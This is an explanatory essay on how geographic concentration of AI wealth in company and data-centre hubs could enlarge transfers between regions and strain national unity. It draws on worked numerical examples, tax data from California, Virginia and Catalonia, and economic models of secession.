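# How geographic concentration of AI wealth could strain transfers between regions and national unity

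## What are transfers between regions?

A transfer between regions is money that moves from taxpayers in one part of a country to residents of another, through either the national budget or a dedicated government scheme. Such transfers existed long before artificial intelligence (AI), but AI could make them much larger because the income from it is concentrating in a few places. Some of these are company hubs, where AI companies, their owners and their highly paid staff are based. Others are compute hubs, which host many data centres or advanced chip plants. National taxes raise more from a region when people there earn more, so a boom in one region increases the tax it pays even if no law changes.

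Prosperous regions in several countries have objected to such payments, and some have tried to secede. Whether AI hubs would do the same depends partly on how large the payments become and whether people can see them.

### Transfers that no law mentions

Most of the money moves between regions without anyone deciding that it should. A national government taxes people according to their income, and it spends on pensions, health care or defence with little regard to how much tax each place has paid. Regions with many high earners therefore pay in more than they get back. Economists define a region's net contribution as the taxes its residents and firms pay to the national government minus what that government spends on the region. A region that gets back more than it pays has a negative net contribution.

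New Yorkers receive about the average amount of federal spending per person but pay more federal tax than average. *Giving or Getting?* (Holland and Schumacher, 2025), a study by the Rockefeller Institute of Government and New York State's budget office, puts the federal taxes collected from New York in fiscal year 2023 at $16,145 per resident, against a national average of $12,662. Federal spending in the state was $16,819 per resident, against a national average of $16,760. The extra tax of about $3,500 per person results from the income tax, not from a law ordering New York to pay more. Higher rates on higher incomes add to the difference. In tax year 2022, the top 1% of earners nationally had 22.4% of the income and paid 40.4% of the income tax.

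People pay the taxes that fund these transfers, and a figure for New York is an average across its residents. The state ranked fourth in federal taxes per person but 32nd in median household income after Holland and Schumacher adjusted for the cost of living, and its poverty rate was the ninth highest in the country. A low-income family in the Bronx gains from the federal budget much as a similar family in Mississippi does, even though New Yorkers on average pay more federal tax than other Americans.

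The same thing happens in the United Kingdom, where London and the South East stand apart from every other region. According to the Economics Observatory, a website where economists answer questions of public interest, London's payment to the rest of the country in 2024/25 was larger relative to the city's economy than in any earlier year on record.

### An example with three regions

Suppose a country has three regions with equal populations and incomes of 150, 100 and 50 per head. The national government levies a flat 30% income tax and spends the proceeds equally on everybody. It collects 45, 30 and 15 per head, an average of 30, so it spends 30 per head everywhere. The richest region makes a net contribution of 15 per head, which is 10% of its income. The middle region breaks even, and the poorest receives a net 15 per head.

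Now AI doubles the income of the richest region to 300, and incomes in the other two stay where they were.

| Per head | Richest | Middle | Poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the boom** | | | |
| Income | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| Tax at 30% | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| National spending | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Net contribution | 15 | 0 | −15 |
| **After the boom** | | | |
| Income | 300 | 100 | 50 |
| Tax at 30% | 90 | 30 | 15 |
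| National spending | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Net contribution | 45 | −15 | −30 |

Without any change in tax rates or spending rules, the richest region's net contribution has tripled, rising from 10% to 15% of its income. The middle region has gone from breaking even to receiving 15.

This happens because, under these rules, a region's net contribution per head equals the tax rate times the gap between its income and the national average. Before the boom, the richest region's gap was 50, so at a 30% tax rate it paid 15. The boom raised the national average from 100 to 150 but raised the region's income from 150 to 300, so the gap grew to 150 and the payment to 45. The region's residents are still far better off, with 255 each in after-tax income and public spending, up from 135. They may weigh the payment of 45 against that gain of 120, or they may look only at the 45.

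A region's size also affects how much of the money leaves. The richest region here has a third of the population, so a third of its extra tax comes back as spending. Out of every 100 in new income, 30 goes in tax, of which 10 returns and 20 leaves. A hub with a twentieth of the population would get back only 1.5, and 28.5 would leave. The more narrowly AI income is concentrated, the closer the outflow comes to the full tax.

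The example also assumes that the government spends its windfall, but it could cut taxes instead. With the larger national income, a tax rate of 20% would pay for the old spending of 30 per head. The richest region would then make a net contribution of 30, which is twice as much as before the boom but still 10% of its income. The middle region would receive a net 10.

### Transfers by explicit scheme

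Many countries also use fiscal equalization, which is a system of payments by formula meant to let poorer regional governments offer comparable services at comparable tax rates. Without it, where regional governments run schools or hospitals and pay for them partly out of their own taxes, a poor region has to choose between worse services and higher tax rates. *Fiscal equalisation in OECD countries*, a survey of the OECD's mostly rich member countries, treats equalization as the natural companion of decentralization, since regional governments without fiscal powers would not need it.

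The formulas usually start from fiscal capacity, which is the revenue a region could raise per resident if it taxed at average rates. Measuring capacity instead of actual revenue keeps a region from looking poor merely because it taxes lightly. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the New York senator who made the state's federal balance a public issue, also distinguished tax capacity from "tax effort", meaning how much of its capacity a state uses. Some formulas also allow for costs, because the same service can cost more to provide in one region than in another, as the Forum of Federations' *Problems of equalisation in federal systems* points out.

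In vertical equalization, the national government pays poorer regions out of its own budget. In horizontal equalization, richer regional governments pay poorer ones, an arrangement the OECD also calls the "Robin Hood principle". Australia, Canada and Japan have only the vertical kind, while other countries combine the two. In Switzerland, the national government pays about two thirds of the total and the cantons (regions) pay the rest.

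Suppose that, before the boom, each of the three regions also runs its own schools, and the average regional tax rate is 10%. Fiscal capacity is then 15, 10 and 5 per head, and the poorest region would need a 30% tax to match what the richest raises at 10%. If the national government lifts the poorest region to the average, it pays out 5 per head. The richest region supplies half of all national taxes, so its residents pay 2.5 of that as part of their national taxes. If the richest region's government has to send the 5 itself, the cost to its residents doubles and the payment appears as a line in their own regional budget.

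Under a vertical scheme, the people paying for transfers can therefore find them hard to see. In Canada, provincial governments do not pay for equalization directly, because the federal government funds it from general revenue. Taxpayers in the richer provinces still supply much of that revenue, whether or not their province receives equalization payments.

### Rent, autonomy and secession

A government can take more from a boom without driving it away when more of the new income is economic rent, which is income above what is needed to keep a person, firm or asset in its present use. A researcher who earns $1 million a year but would do the same job for $300,000 receives $700,000 in rent. A government could tax away much of that $700,000 and the researcher would keep doing the same work, unless another country offered similar pay and a lower tax. Rent that a firm can move abroad is harder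 to tax than rent tied to a place, such as the extra value of land beside a cluster of AI companies.

A region that objects to its net contribution can seek autonomy, which is the power to decide its own laws, taxes or spending while it stays in the country. Autonomy over taxes may or may not reduce the contribution, depending on what the region still owes to the centre. Secession, a region's departure from a country to form a new state, ends the contribution altogether. If the richest of the three regions left after its boom, it would save 45 per head, before any cost of setting up a new state. The other two would have an average tax revenue of 22.5 per head, so their public spending would fall by half. The middle region, which had been receiving 15 per head, would instead pay 7.5 to the poorest.

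### Why people dispute the size of net contributions

In a real country, nobody records how much each region pays and receives. A region's net contribution is the difference between the two. Both amounts have to be estimated, as the University of Barcelona economist Maite Vilalta explains in *Balances fiscals*, and the estimates depend on choices about which reasonable people differ.

The largest source of disagreement is how to assign spending to regions. The UK's statistics office, the ONS, gives the example of a national museum. An analyst can count its cost as spending in the region where the building stands, or as spending for the regions where its visitors live. The same choice arises for an army base, a ministry or a national parliament. Economists use two methods. The cash-flow method counts taxes where the taxed income, wealth or consumption is located, and spending where the government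 spends the money. The burden-benefit method counts taxes where the people who finally bear them live, and spending where the people who benefit from it live. The cash-flow method better shows how the national budget affects a region's economy, while the burden-benefit method better shows how it affects the region's residents. A capital city with many ministries has a much more favourable balance under the cash-flow method.

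Taxes raise similar problems. The ONS assigns income tax to the region where the taxpayer lives, so when someone commutes to London from another region, their income tax counts toward their home region.

Company tax is even harder to assign to regions, and it is likely to matter a good deal for AI. British companies do not have to report their profits by region, so the ONS divides each company's tax bill according to where its employees are. A firm with 60% of its staff in Scotland counts as paying 60% of its tax there. For about 30% of the tax, the ONS has no usable data on staff and uses the company's registered address instead. An earlier method also assigned some kinds of profit to the region of the registered office. For the United States, Holland and Schumacher assume that owners of capital bear 75% of company tax and wage earners 25%, and they divide each part among the states according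 to their shares of capital income and wages. Their conclusions for New York changed little when they tried other plausible assumptions.

An AI company might employ its researchers in one region, run its data centres in another and have shareholders all over the country. The British method would attribute most of its tax to the researchers' region. The American method would spread the tax across the states, with most attributed to those where people receive the most income from capital. Either method would attribute little to a region with data centres but few employees, even if the company needed those data centres to earn its profits.

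The national deficit can change the answer even more. If the government had spent 45 per head in the three regions before the boom while still collecting only 30 on average, the richest region would have paid 45 and received 45. Its net contribution would have been zero, and the other two regions would have come out ahead. No region would have appeared to pay for another, because the government borrowed the difference. To estimate the underlying transfer, an analyst has to assume how the government will close the deficit. If it cuts spending back to 30, the richest region's net contribution is 15. If it raises everyone's taxes by half, the net contribution is 22.5.

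In fiscal year 2023, the US government spent $6.13 trillion and took in $4.44 trillion, and only New Jersey, Massachusetts and, narrowly, Washington paid in more than they got back. In 2020 and 2021, when pandemic aid was at its height, no state did. New York received $674 per head more than it paid in 2023, but the average across the states was $4,099, so New York was $3,425 per head below average. The comparison with the average is more useful for measuring transfers between states because it largely removes the effect of the deficit.

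Catalonia, the prosperous region of Spain around Barcelona, shows how far the choices can move a result. Its government, the Generalitat de Catalunya, calculates the region's net contribution by both methods and adjusts for the central government's deficit in two ways. Its published totals also allow a calculation with no adjustment at all. For 2022 the results, in billions of euros, are these:

| Treatment of the central deficit | Cash flow | Burden-benefit |
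|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 14.6 | 8.4 |
| Spending cut to match revenue | 19.3 | 13.4 |
| Revenue raised to match spending | 21.1 | 14.7 |

All six figures describe the same year and the same budget, but the highest is two and a half times the lowest. The Generalitat prefers to adjust for a deficit by raising the revenue figure, on the ground that today's borrowing means higher taxes later, and it has traditionally favoured the cash-flow method. That combination gives the largest figure, which the Catalan newspaper Ara used in the headline of *Catalonia's fiscal deficit remains above 21 billion euros* (2026) and calculated as €2,670 for each resident. In a year with a very large budget deficit, the methods can even disagree on whether Catalonia is a net contributor. Vilalta shows that for 2009 they gave anything from a net contribution of €16.4 billion to a net receipt of €4.0 billion.

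Even if people agreed on the size of a region's net contribution, they could still disagree about how large it should be. Vilalta tried one simple standard, under which a region supplies the same share of national revenue as its share of the economy and receives the same share of spending as its share of the population. This is the rule in the three-region example. On that standard, Catalonia's net contribution from 2005 to 2009 would have averaged €7.9 billion a year. By the cash-flow method, with no adjustment for the deficit, it was €13.8 billion. More than half of that would therefore have arisen in any country with proportional taxes and equal spending per head, so the argument is about the other €5.9 billion.

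In *¿Qué nos dicen las nuevas Cuentas Territorializadas?* (2014), the Spanish economist Ángel de la Fuente searched the official regional accounts for all of Spain for budget items whose split between regions might be unfair. The balances from these items totaled about €11.4 billion, or 1.1% of Spanish GDP, which he thought was a manageable problem.

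## Where does AI wealth end up, and which governments can tax it?

When a business in Ohio pays for an AI service, the money goes to several places. Part of it pays researchers and engineers, many of whom live around San Francisco. Another part pays for computers and electricity in a data centre, which may be in Virginia or Texas, and those computers contain chips made in Taiwan and South Korea. Anything left over is profit, which belongs to shareholders who can live anywhere. Investors also bid up a company's shares when they expect large profits later, so its owners and staff can become rich years before it earns those profits.

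Different governments tax each kind of income. For an American region, the pattern is roughly this:

| Income | Where it goes | Main taxes |
|---|---|---|
| Stock pay and share gains | Where staff and owners live | Federal and state income tax |
| Company profits | Shareholders everywhere | Federal company tax, and state company taxes that mostly follow sales |
| Data-centre property and equipment | The host county and state | Local property tax, and state sales tax that many states waive |
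| Chip manufacturing | Mainly Taiwan and South Korea | Those governments' company taxes |

### Stock pay and share gains

AI companies gathered in a few cities early on. Muro and Liu (2021), in *How to prevent a winner-take-most outcome for the U.S. AI economy*, found that 15 metropolitan areas, including San Francisco and San Jose in the Bay Area, had 50% to 60% of the country's AI firms and AI hiring. They expected the pattern to last, because the places that pioneer a technology tend to dominate its industry for decades. Their count predates ChatGPT, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Meta all have their headquarters in the Bay Area today. The last five were together worth $15 trillion in late 2025, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office, California's nonpartisan budget adviser to the legislature.

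Much of this value reaches employees as restricted stock, which is shares that the employer promises and then delivers in instalments. Suppose an engineer receives 1,000 shares when the price is $300. Tax law treats this as $300,000 of ordinary pay, and the employer usually sells some of the shares at once to cover the tax. If the price had doubled before that day, the tax on the same work would have at least doubled.

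The Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes* (2026) estimated on 2 December 2026 that stock pay at ten large technology companies now yields about $14 billion a year in state income tax. That is about 13% of the income tax that California employers withhold from pay, up from roughly 6% in 2023, and it accounts for nearly 40% of the growth in withholding so far in 2026. The estimates are based on company accounts and on assumptions about how many of each company's staff live in California. They exclude Anthropic, which has only just listed its shares. Its listing added about $1 billion to the state's receipts in November alone, a one-time gain, and its stock pay will add more from now on.

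Chas Alamo, who made the estimate, told the newsroom CalMatters that the boost came from a relatively small number of employees. The number of jobs in the Bay Area's information industry fell by 1.3% between September 2024 and August 2025, while share prices rose sharply.

The federal government collects more tax from the same shares than California does. The top federal income tax rate is 37%, about three times California's top rates, so California's $14 billion is probably accompanied by roughly $30 billion to $40 billion in federal tax. That federal tax increases California's net contribution to the federal budget. A smaller transfer happens within the state, because California collects much of its share of the tax from the Bay Area and spends it statewide.

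Founders and early investors are harder to tax than employees. They already own their shares, and they owe no income tax on a rise in the price until they sell. A founder can hold the shares for life, borrow against them to fund spending, and leave them to heirs, who will owe no income tax on gains made before the founder's death. A company can therefore create a large fortune in California while its founder pays the state very little tax.

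### A budget tied to the stock market

California's income tax revenue rises and falls with the share prices of a handful of companies. In March 2026, the state's Legislative Analyst's Office reviewed earlier market falls and found that small, short ones did little lasting damage, but major ones cut income tax revenue by 30% for three years. Personal income tax raised about $152 billion in the 2025–26 budget year, so a 30% drop would cost the state about $46 billion a year, more than it collects from its corporation tax.

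California's Legislative Analyst's Office thinks a large fall is a serious possibility. Its November report, *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), calls the boom a likely speculative bubble and works through a scenario in which share prices peak at the end of 2026 and crash during 2027. In that scenario, annual deficits would exceed $30 billion, more than the state's reserves and borrowing capacity could cover. Even without a crash, the state would face a deficit of $2 billion in 2027–28 and about $15 billion a year from 2028–29, according to Yu's *Becerra faces a $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (2026). The legislature has already committed the state to more spending than its revenue will cover, and the boom has hidden part of the gap.

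The head of Nvidia and some Wall Street analysts reject the idea that AI shares are in a bubble. They may be right about how much AI will change the economy, but investors can still overpay for shares in a technology that works as well as they hoped.

During the boom, California's net contribution to the federal budget rises with its stock pay. Pew Charitable Trusts' *State tax revenue stabilizes but budget pressures persist* (2026) found that growth in California's tax revenue was lifting the total for all 50 states. The state's net federal contribution would shrink after a crash, and poorer states that had come to rely on federal spending paid for by AI incomes would have to find the money elsewhere.

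### Company profits

The region where AI companies are based collects much less tax from their profits than from their stock. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Multiyear Revenue Outlook* puts California's corporation tax revenue at $45.3 billion for 2025–26, less than a third of what the personal income tax raised.

The federal government taxes a company's whole profit at 21%. States tax only a share of it, set by formula, and California bases that share on where the customers are. If a San Francisco AI company such as Anthropic makes 10% of its sales to Californians, it owes California tax on 10% of its profit. It would owe the same if it moved its headquarters to Texas, because California's claim depends on what its 39 million residents buy. The company also owes tax to other states where it has customers, if they tax profits in a similar way. The British method of estimating regional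 taxes follows a company's staff, so it would credit far more of the tax to the region where they work.

A company that spends more than it earns owes no profit tax, while its employees still owe income tax on their stock. Research tax credits also reduce companies' tax bills. In May 2026, California's governor proposed a permanent limit on the credits that companies can use, and the Legislative Analyst's Office called it a reasonable way to raise money. The governor also proposed extending the state sales tax to software however the seller delivers it. Any state could tax software this way, including one with no AI companies, because sales tax depends on where the buyer is.

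### Data centres and the governments that host them

Data centres employ few people, so they bring in little income tax, but local governments can tax the expensive property they contain. Loudoun County, Virginia, a suburb of Washington, D.C., claims the highest concentration of data centres in the world. For 2026 it has set an annual tax of $0.805 per $100 of land and buildings and $4.15 per $100 of business equipment such as servers, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate*. Servers assessed at $100 million bring in $4.15 million a year, about five times as much as houses of the same value.

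Loudoun County, Virginia, expects $1.3 billion from data centres this year, as Sowers reported in *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (2026). That is nearly $3,000 per resident. Buddy Rizer, the county's development director, gave a figure of $1.2 billion to SWVA Today in *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*, and said the county had built 32 schools with the money. In his presentation *Workloads Watts Where They Land* (2025), Rizer put data centres at 38% of the county's general revenue on less than 3% of its land. The property tax rate has fallen by more than a third from $1.285 in the 2012 budget year.

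The tax income lasts only if companies keep buying servers, because servers lose value quickly. Once the $100 million of servers is assessed at $50 million, it brings in half as much tax. Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) describes how the county has had to keep approving new data centres to maintain its revenue, despite growing opposition from residents. One retired teacher offered to pay up to $1,500 a year more in property tax if it would stop them. The county has set up a fund to soften a fall in revenue, and most of the money in it will come from data centres. Its dependence on them is still growing. Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026), a civic group's summary, attributes 45% of local taxes, and 69% of their latest increase, to data centres.

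Virginia's state government has done much worse than Loudoun. Companies normally pay sales tax on servers, but Virginia exempts data centres that meet certain conditions. The legislature's audit commission estimated that between 2021 and 2025 the exemption saved companies an average of $811.5 million a year, while the business it attracted generated $179.4 million a year in state tax. That is about 22 cents for each dollar companies saved (Potomac Local News, *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1*, 2026). The exemption also costs far more than first estimated. *Virginia's Data Center Tax Debate* (2026), from the Commonwealth Institute, a think tank that wants the industry to pay more, puts the first estimate at $2.1 million a year and the cost in the 2025 budget year at $1.9 billion. Five companies received 82% of the benefit in 2023.

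The 22 cents excludes local property tax, which is most of what data centres pay. Loudoun's $1.3 billion is about twice the state's average annual loss of $632 million, but less than the $1.9 billion figure, a comparison opponents of the exemption have made. The dispute depends on how many data centres would have come to Virginia anyway, because the state gave up revenue on those and got nothing in return. Whatever the answer, the exemption transfers money within Virginia. Taxpayers across the state forgo sales tax that would have paid for schools and roads, while the property tax goes to the few counties with data centres.

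Virginia's data centre tax exemption produced about $6.10 of labour income for each dollar of tax forgone, the second-best result among the state's business incentives, according to Cardinal News' *A state study found that data center tax break was Virginia's 2nd best incentive* (2026). However, only a small part of that income returns to the state as tax. National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies* argues that the exemption is not a subsidy, because servers are production equipment and 46 states already exempt factory machinery from sales tax or have no sales tax. Exempting equipment is sound tax design, since a tax on it feeds into the price of whatever the equipment makes, but this does not explain why a state should offer the exemption only to data centres above a certain size.

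Competition between states helps explain why they offer tax incentives for data centres. At least 38 states do so, according to *2026 tax preference review* (Whitaker, van Moorsel and Thomas, 2026), an official study for Washington State. A state that offers no incentives risks losing data centres to a neighbour. In Washington's urban counties, companies saved $42.4 million in tax and reported 53 new well-paid permanent jobs, or $800,000 of forgone tax per job. However, the companies also paid more in property tax.

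Harpel (2026), an adviser on business incentives, lists Ohio, Arizona and Illinois among the states that have recently suspended their data-centre incentives. Texas, one of the largest data-centre regions in the country, has no personal income tax, so it depends on sales and property taxes to raise revenue from the boom. Its governor, Greg Abbott, has proposed ending the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, according to The Commonwealth Institute.

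Virginia's senate tried to end the state's own tax exemption for data centres from 2027, and the dispute held up the budget for months. Legislators kept the exemption and created a two-year tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on the electricity that data centres use. The state will return any revenue above $600 million a year, the amount the tax would raise on about 55 billion kilowatt-hours.

### Chip plants in Taiwan and South Korea

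The most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, where TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, has its main plants in Hsinchu, Taichung and Tainan. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of the specialized memory that AI processors need. Many of their plants are in Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, which was already among the country's richest areas. In both places, the wealth is largely company profit, and the central government collects most of the tax on it. American regions get little of that tax, even when the chips are used in a data centre in Virginia.

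Taiwan's central government collects the company tax and passes part of it to cities and counties. South Korea has a local company tax in addition to the national one, worth about a tenth as much. Each company divides it among the municipalities where it operates, according to its staff and floor space there, so the revenue of a city with a chip plant rises and falls directly with the company's profits. Samsung owed no company tax for 2023 after heavy losses on memory chips, and cities such as Suwon and Hwaseong lost revenue they had counted on.

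### How easily the income can move

Personal fortunes are the easiest kind of AI wealth to move. Shareholders normally owe state tax on a gain to the state where they live when they sell. If a founder moves from California to Texas or Florida, which do not tax personal income, and then sells the shares, the founder owes California nothing on the gain.

Stock pay is harder to move out of California's reach, because the state taxes the part that an employee earned by working there. Someone who leaves the state halfway through earning their shares still owes California tax on about half of them. Moving doesn't avoid federal tax, which American citizens owe even when they live abroad. If a founder moves from Palo Alto to Miami, the federal government collects the same amount, but Florida's net contribution to the federal budget rises and California's falls.

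In November 2026, Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, including assets they had not sold. A healthcare workers' union put it on the ballot, and most of the money would have gone to healthcare. The union expected the tax to raise $100 billion, which implies about $2 trillion of taxable wealth. Voters rejected it by 52.8% to 47.2%, as Hwang reported in *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026), after billionaires had spent $378 million against it. Voters also narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets unless another public vote undoes it.

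Opponents warned that billionaires would leave and California would lose their future income tax. The measure covered anyone who lived in the state on 1 January 2026, so nobody could avoid it by moving after the vote. People could still avoid it by leaving before that date, and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, moved several of his companies' registrations out of California shortly before then. The tax never took effect, so nobody knows how many others would have left.

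The cost to the state would have depended on how much tax the people who left had been paying. If departures had cost California $3 billion a year in income tax, the losses would have taken 33 years to equal the $100 billion, ignoring interest. At $10 billion a year, they would have taken ten years. The smaller figure is more likely because founders who rarely sell shares pay little income tax. The larger risk was that they would also move their companies' offices and the staff whose stock pay brings in $14 billion a year.

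Experience with income tax suggests staff do not move easily. California has taxed its top earners at 10% to 12% for years, and the AI industry grew up there anyway. In the same election, voters made those rates permanent. Several other states also raised taxes on high incomes in 2026, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Washington's voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, which applies in Seattle, where Amazon is based and which is close to Microsoft. Researchers want to work near other researchers, and anyone who leaves gives that up. Part of what they earn in the Bay Area is therefore economic rent tied to the place, and California can tax it as long as the whole cluster does not move.

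Data centres are harder to move than people but easier to move than land. A company cannot move a finished building to another state, and Virginia's electricity tax relies on that. But the servers inside wear out or become obsolete within a few years, and the owner can put the replacements somewhere else. Companies therefore ask for long-term tax guarantees, and Virginia's exemption now runs until at least 2035. Chip plants take longer to build and cost far more, so they stay where they are for decades, although subsidies can attract new ones. TSMC, for example, has built plants in Arizona.

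Oil fields cannot move, so a company that wants oil from the Norwegian part of the North Sea has to drill there and pay Norway's taxes, which take 78% of the profit. Companies keep producing because the remaining 22% still makes the investment worthwhile, so most of what Norway takes is economic rent. No American state could tax its AI founders that heavily while its neighbours charged them nothing, because the founders could move. A region with oil would also keep the oil if it left its country, whereas the Bay Area would have to persuade the people who work at its AI companies to stay.

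## Why might a prosperous region want to leave its country?

A prosperous region that secedes stops paying its net contribution to the rest of the country, but it also loses whatever it gained from belonging to a larger country. Economists who study secession weigh the saving against the loss. They also look at who makes the decision, because leaving can enrich some residents and cost others a great deal.

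### What a large country saves

Many government services, such as an army or a legal system, cost nearly the same no matter how many people use them. Spolaore (2012), in *The Economics of Political Borders*, notes that countries with more people spend a smaller share of national income on government, because more taxpayers split these fixed costs. But everyone in a country lives under the same laws and foreign policy, and people in larger countries usually disagree more about what those should be.

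The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore modeled this trade-off in *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997). In their model, citizens are spread evenly along a line, and each person's position represents both where they live and what they want from government. A government in the middle suits people less the farther they are from it.

Suppose the line runs from 0 to 100, and each point of distance from the government bothers a person as much as paying 1 more in tax. People in the united country live 25 points from the government on average. If the country splits in half and each half sets up its own government, the average distance falls to 12.5, but the cost per head doubles because each government has half as many taxpayers. Splitting is therefore worthwhile only if the united government costs less than 12.5 per head.

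Alesina and Spolaore conclude that voters will create too many countries unless transfers compensate people far from a country's centre. These people pay the same tax as everyone else for a government that suits them less, and when they leave they can ignore the higher taxes that the remaining citizens will face. Free trade increases the number of countries further, because firms in a small country can then sell to the whole world.

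Everyone in the model has the same income, so it explains why a region with unusual preferences might leave its country, but not why a rich region might.

### When the payment exceeds the gain

In the three-region example, suppose that leaving would cost the richest region 12% of its income, because government would be more expensive and the home market smaller. Before the AI boom, the region's net contribution was 10% of its income. Leaving would have saved it 15 per head and cost it 18, so it was better off staying. After the boom, its contribution is 15% of its income. Leaving would now save 45 per head and cost 36, so the region would gain 9 per head by leaving.

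A much smaller boom would be enough. At a tax rate of 30%, a region's net contribution reaches 12% of its income once it earns two thirds more than the national average. The richest region would reach that point if its income rose by 25%, from 150 to 187.5.

The gain from union may also shrink as a share of income. If that gain came entirely from splitting fixed costs, it would stay at 18 per head after the boom, or 6% of income, and the motive to leave would be 27 per head instead of 9.

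A motive of this size may not be enough, because becoming independent is itself costly. In Sablik (2015), *The Secession Question*, the political scientist Robert Young gives the example of a region that loses 5% to 10% of GDP for a few years while it settles its currency, debts and trade relations. If the richest region lost 10% of its income a year for four years and then gained 3% a year, it would take about 13 more years to recover the loss, ignoring interest. Most countries also resist losing territory, sometimes with force. After the American Civil War, the South did not regain its 1860 level of consumption per person until 1904.

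### Estimates of the cost of independence

The economists David Comerford and José Rodríguez Mora used a trade model to estimate what independence would cost three European regions. The estimated loss ranged from 8.5% of GDP in Scotland to 16% in the Basque Country, with Catalonia in between. *Is Secessionism Mostly about Income or Identity?* (Desmet, Ortuño Ortín and Özak, 2022) compares these losses with an estimate that Brexit would cost the United Kingdom 1% to 3% of its living standards. A region has more to lose because it usually trades far more heavily with the rest of its country than a whole country does with its neighbours.

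If the estimate for Catalonia is right, leaving would cost it more than it would save. Catalonia's economy was worth roughly €260 billion in 2022, so the six official figures for its net contribution, which range from €8.4 billion to €21.1 billion, equal 3% to 8% of GDP. Even the largest is below the smallest of the three estimated losses.

The result depends on how much trade a new border would stop. Desmet and his co-authors think that borders matter less than they used to, because small countries can now reach foreign markets through trade agreements. The economist Andrew Rose's study of more than 200 countries, which Sablik cites, found no strong evidence that a country's size affects its prosperity. But small countries that have traded across the same border for a century have had time to adjust to it, unlike a newly independent region. In the former Yugoslavia, even the countries that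 left quickly and with little fighting suffered large losses at first, and later they mostly returned to their old growth path, with no sign of a gain from independence.

A hub of companies that sell software worldwide would probably lose less trade by leaving than a region whose factories supply the rest of the country. The 12% in the example could therefore be too high for such a hub, though no study has estimated the figure for one.

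### Who inside the region would gain

*The Break up of Nations* (Bolton and Roland, 1995) presents a theory of secession based on disagreement over redistribution. In the model, a government taxes all incomes at one rate and returns the money in equal payments, and voters choose the rate by majority. Each region can also vote to leave, but leaving makes everyone in it somewhat poorer. A rich region may want to leave because it prefers lower taxes or because it would no longer share its tax base. A poor region may also want to leave if its voters want more redistribution than the rest of the country will accept.

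In a majority vote, the outcome depends on the voter in the middle, who may earn much less than the average where a few people own the AI companies. Suppose that after the boom the typical voter in the richest region earns 120 and a founder earns 3,000, while the average is still 300. Leaving would cut every income by 12%. The new state could keep the 30% tax and spend more, or keep spending at 45 per head and cut the tax to about 17%.

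| Gain or loss from leaving | Typical voter | Founder |
|---|---|---|
| Same tax, more spending | +24 | −218 |
| Same spending, lower tax | +4 | +90 |

The average resident gains 9 whether the new state spends the money or cuts taxes. But if voters expect spending, a majority could choose independence while the founders oppose it. If they expect a tax cut, the founders have much more reason to campaign for independence than the typical voter has to support it.

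Vanschoonbeek (2016), in *Regional (In)Stability in Europe*, found another reason the richest residents might prefer that their region stay in the country. When people elsewhere in the country disagree about what the government should do, they value its services less and vote for lower taxes, which suits the rich.

Bolton and Roland also found that the incentive to separate disappears if people and capital are perfectly mobile, because two states could not then keep very different tax rates for long. People in the Bay Area are not that mobile, since many AI researchers have stayed there despite California's high income tax.

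### Lower taxes to keep a rich region

A national government that fears losing a rich region can tax it less. As Sablik describes, James Buchanan and Roger Faith reasoned in 1987 that a group of taxpayers can leave by forming its own state, much as an unhappy individual can move abroad. A ruling group can therefore tax the others only up to the point at which they are barely better off staying. At that limit nobody secedes, but the possibility of secession has still kept taxes down.

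A comment on *The Theory of 'Internal Exit'* pointed out that the article had overlooked how separation disrupts markets and so changes people's private incomes. If leaving cost nothing, the richest region in the example would have a motive to go as soon as it made any net contribution. Because leaving would cost it 12% of its income, the government can collect a net contribution of up to 36 per head from it after the boom, which it reaches with a tax rate of 24%. The region's threat to leave therefore reduces national spending from 45 to 36 per head and the poorest region's net receipt from 30 to 24, even though no region has left.

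Lower taxes may not hold the country together, because they can make a poorer region want to leave. Bolton and Roland suggested that in Belgium, less redistribution might keep Flanders in the country but revive separatism in Wallonia, which is poorer and further to the left. The poorest region in the numerical example could not credibly threaten to leave, because on its own it would raise only 12 per head at a 24% tax, a third of what it gets from the union. Such a threat is more plausible where the income gap is small.

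The government can also make a separate deal with one region. Claeys and Martire argue in *If You Want Me to Stay, Pay* that Valle d'Aosta in Italy and the Basque Country in Spain are net recipients of transfers, despite being well off, because they can credibly threaten to secede. They also argue that such deals prevent the country from negotiating a more efficient system for everyone.

### Income and identity in one formula

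In the 2023 version of their paper, Desmet, Özak and Ortuño-Ortin combine a region's income and its identity in a single model. They write a person's well-being, u, as

u = x + α × S^δ × G^β

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | What the person can spend after tax |
| G | The country's total spending on public goods |
| S | The share of the country's people who belong to the person's identity group, such as speakers of the same language |
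| α | How much people value public goods compared with private spending |
| β | How well extra public spending keeps its value, from 0 to 1 |
| δ | How much the size of the group affects the value of public goods, from 0 to 1 |

When a government pays for public goods by taxing all incomes at the same rate, a person with twice the income pays twice as much for the same goods, and so prefers a lower tax rate than most voters do. Someone from a small identity group also prefers a lower rate, because public goods designed for the majority are worth less to them.

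Secession can solve both problems. Richer residents no longer pay a tax rate that poorer voters elsewhere have chosen. A language group that made up a tenth of the old country might make up nearly all of the new one, so S rises. The disadvantage is that a smaller economy has to pay for the new state's public goods. The value of α doesn't affect the decision, because it changes the gains and losses in the same proportion.

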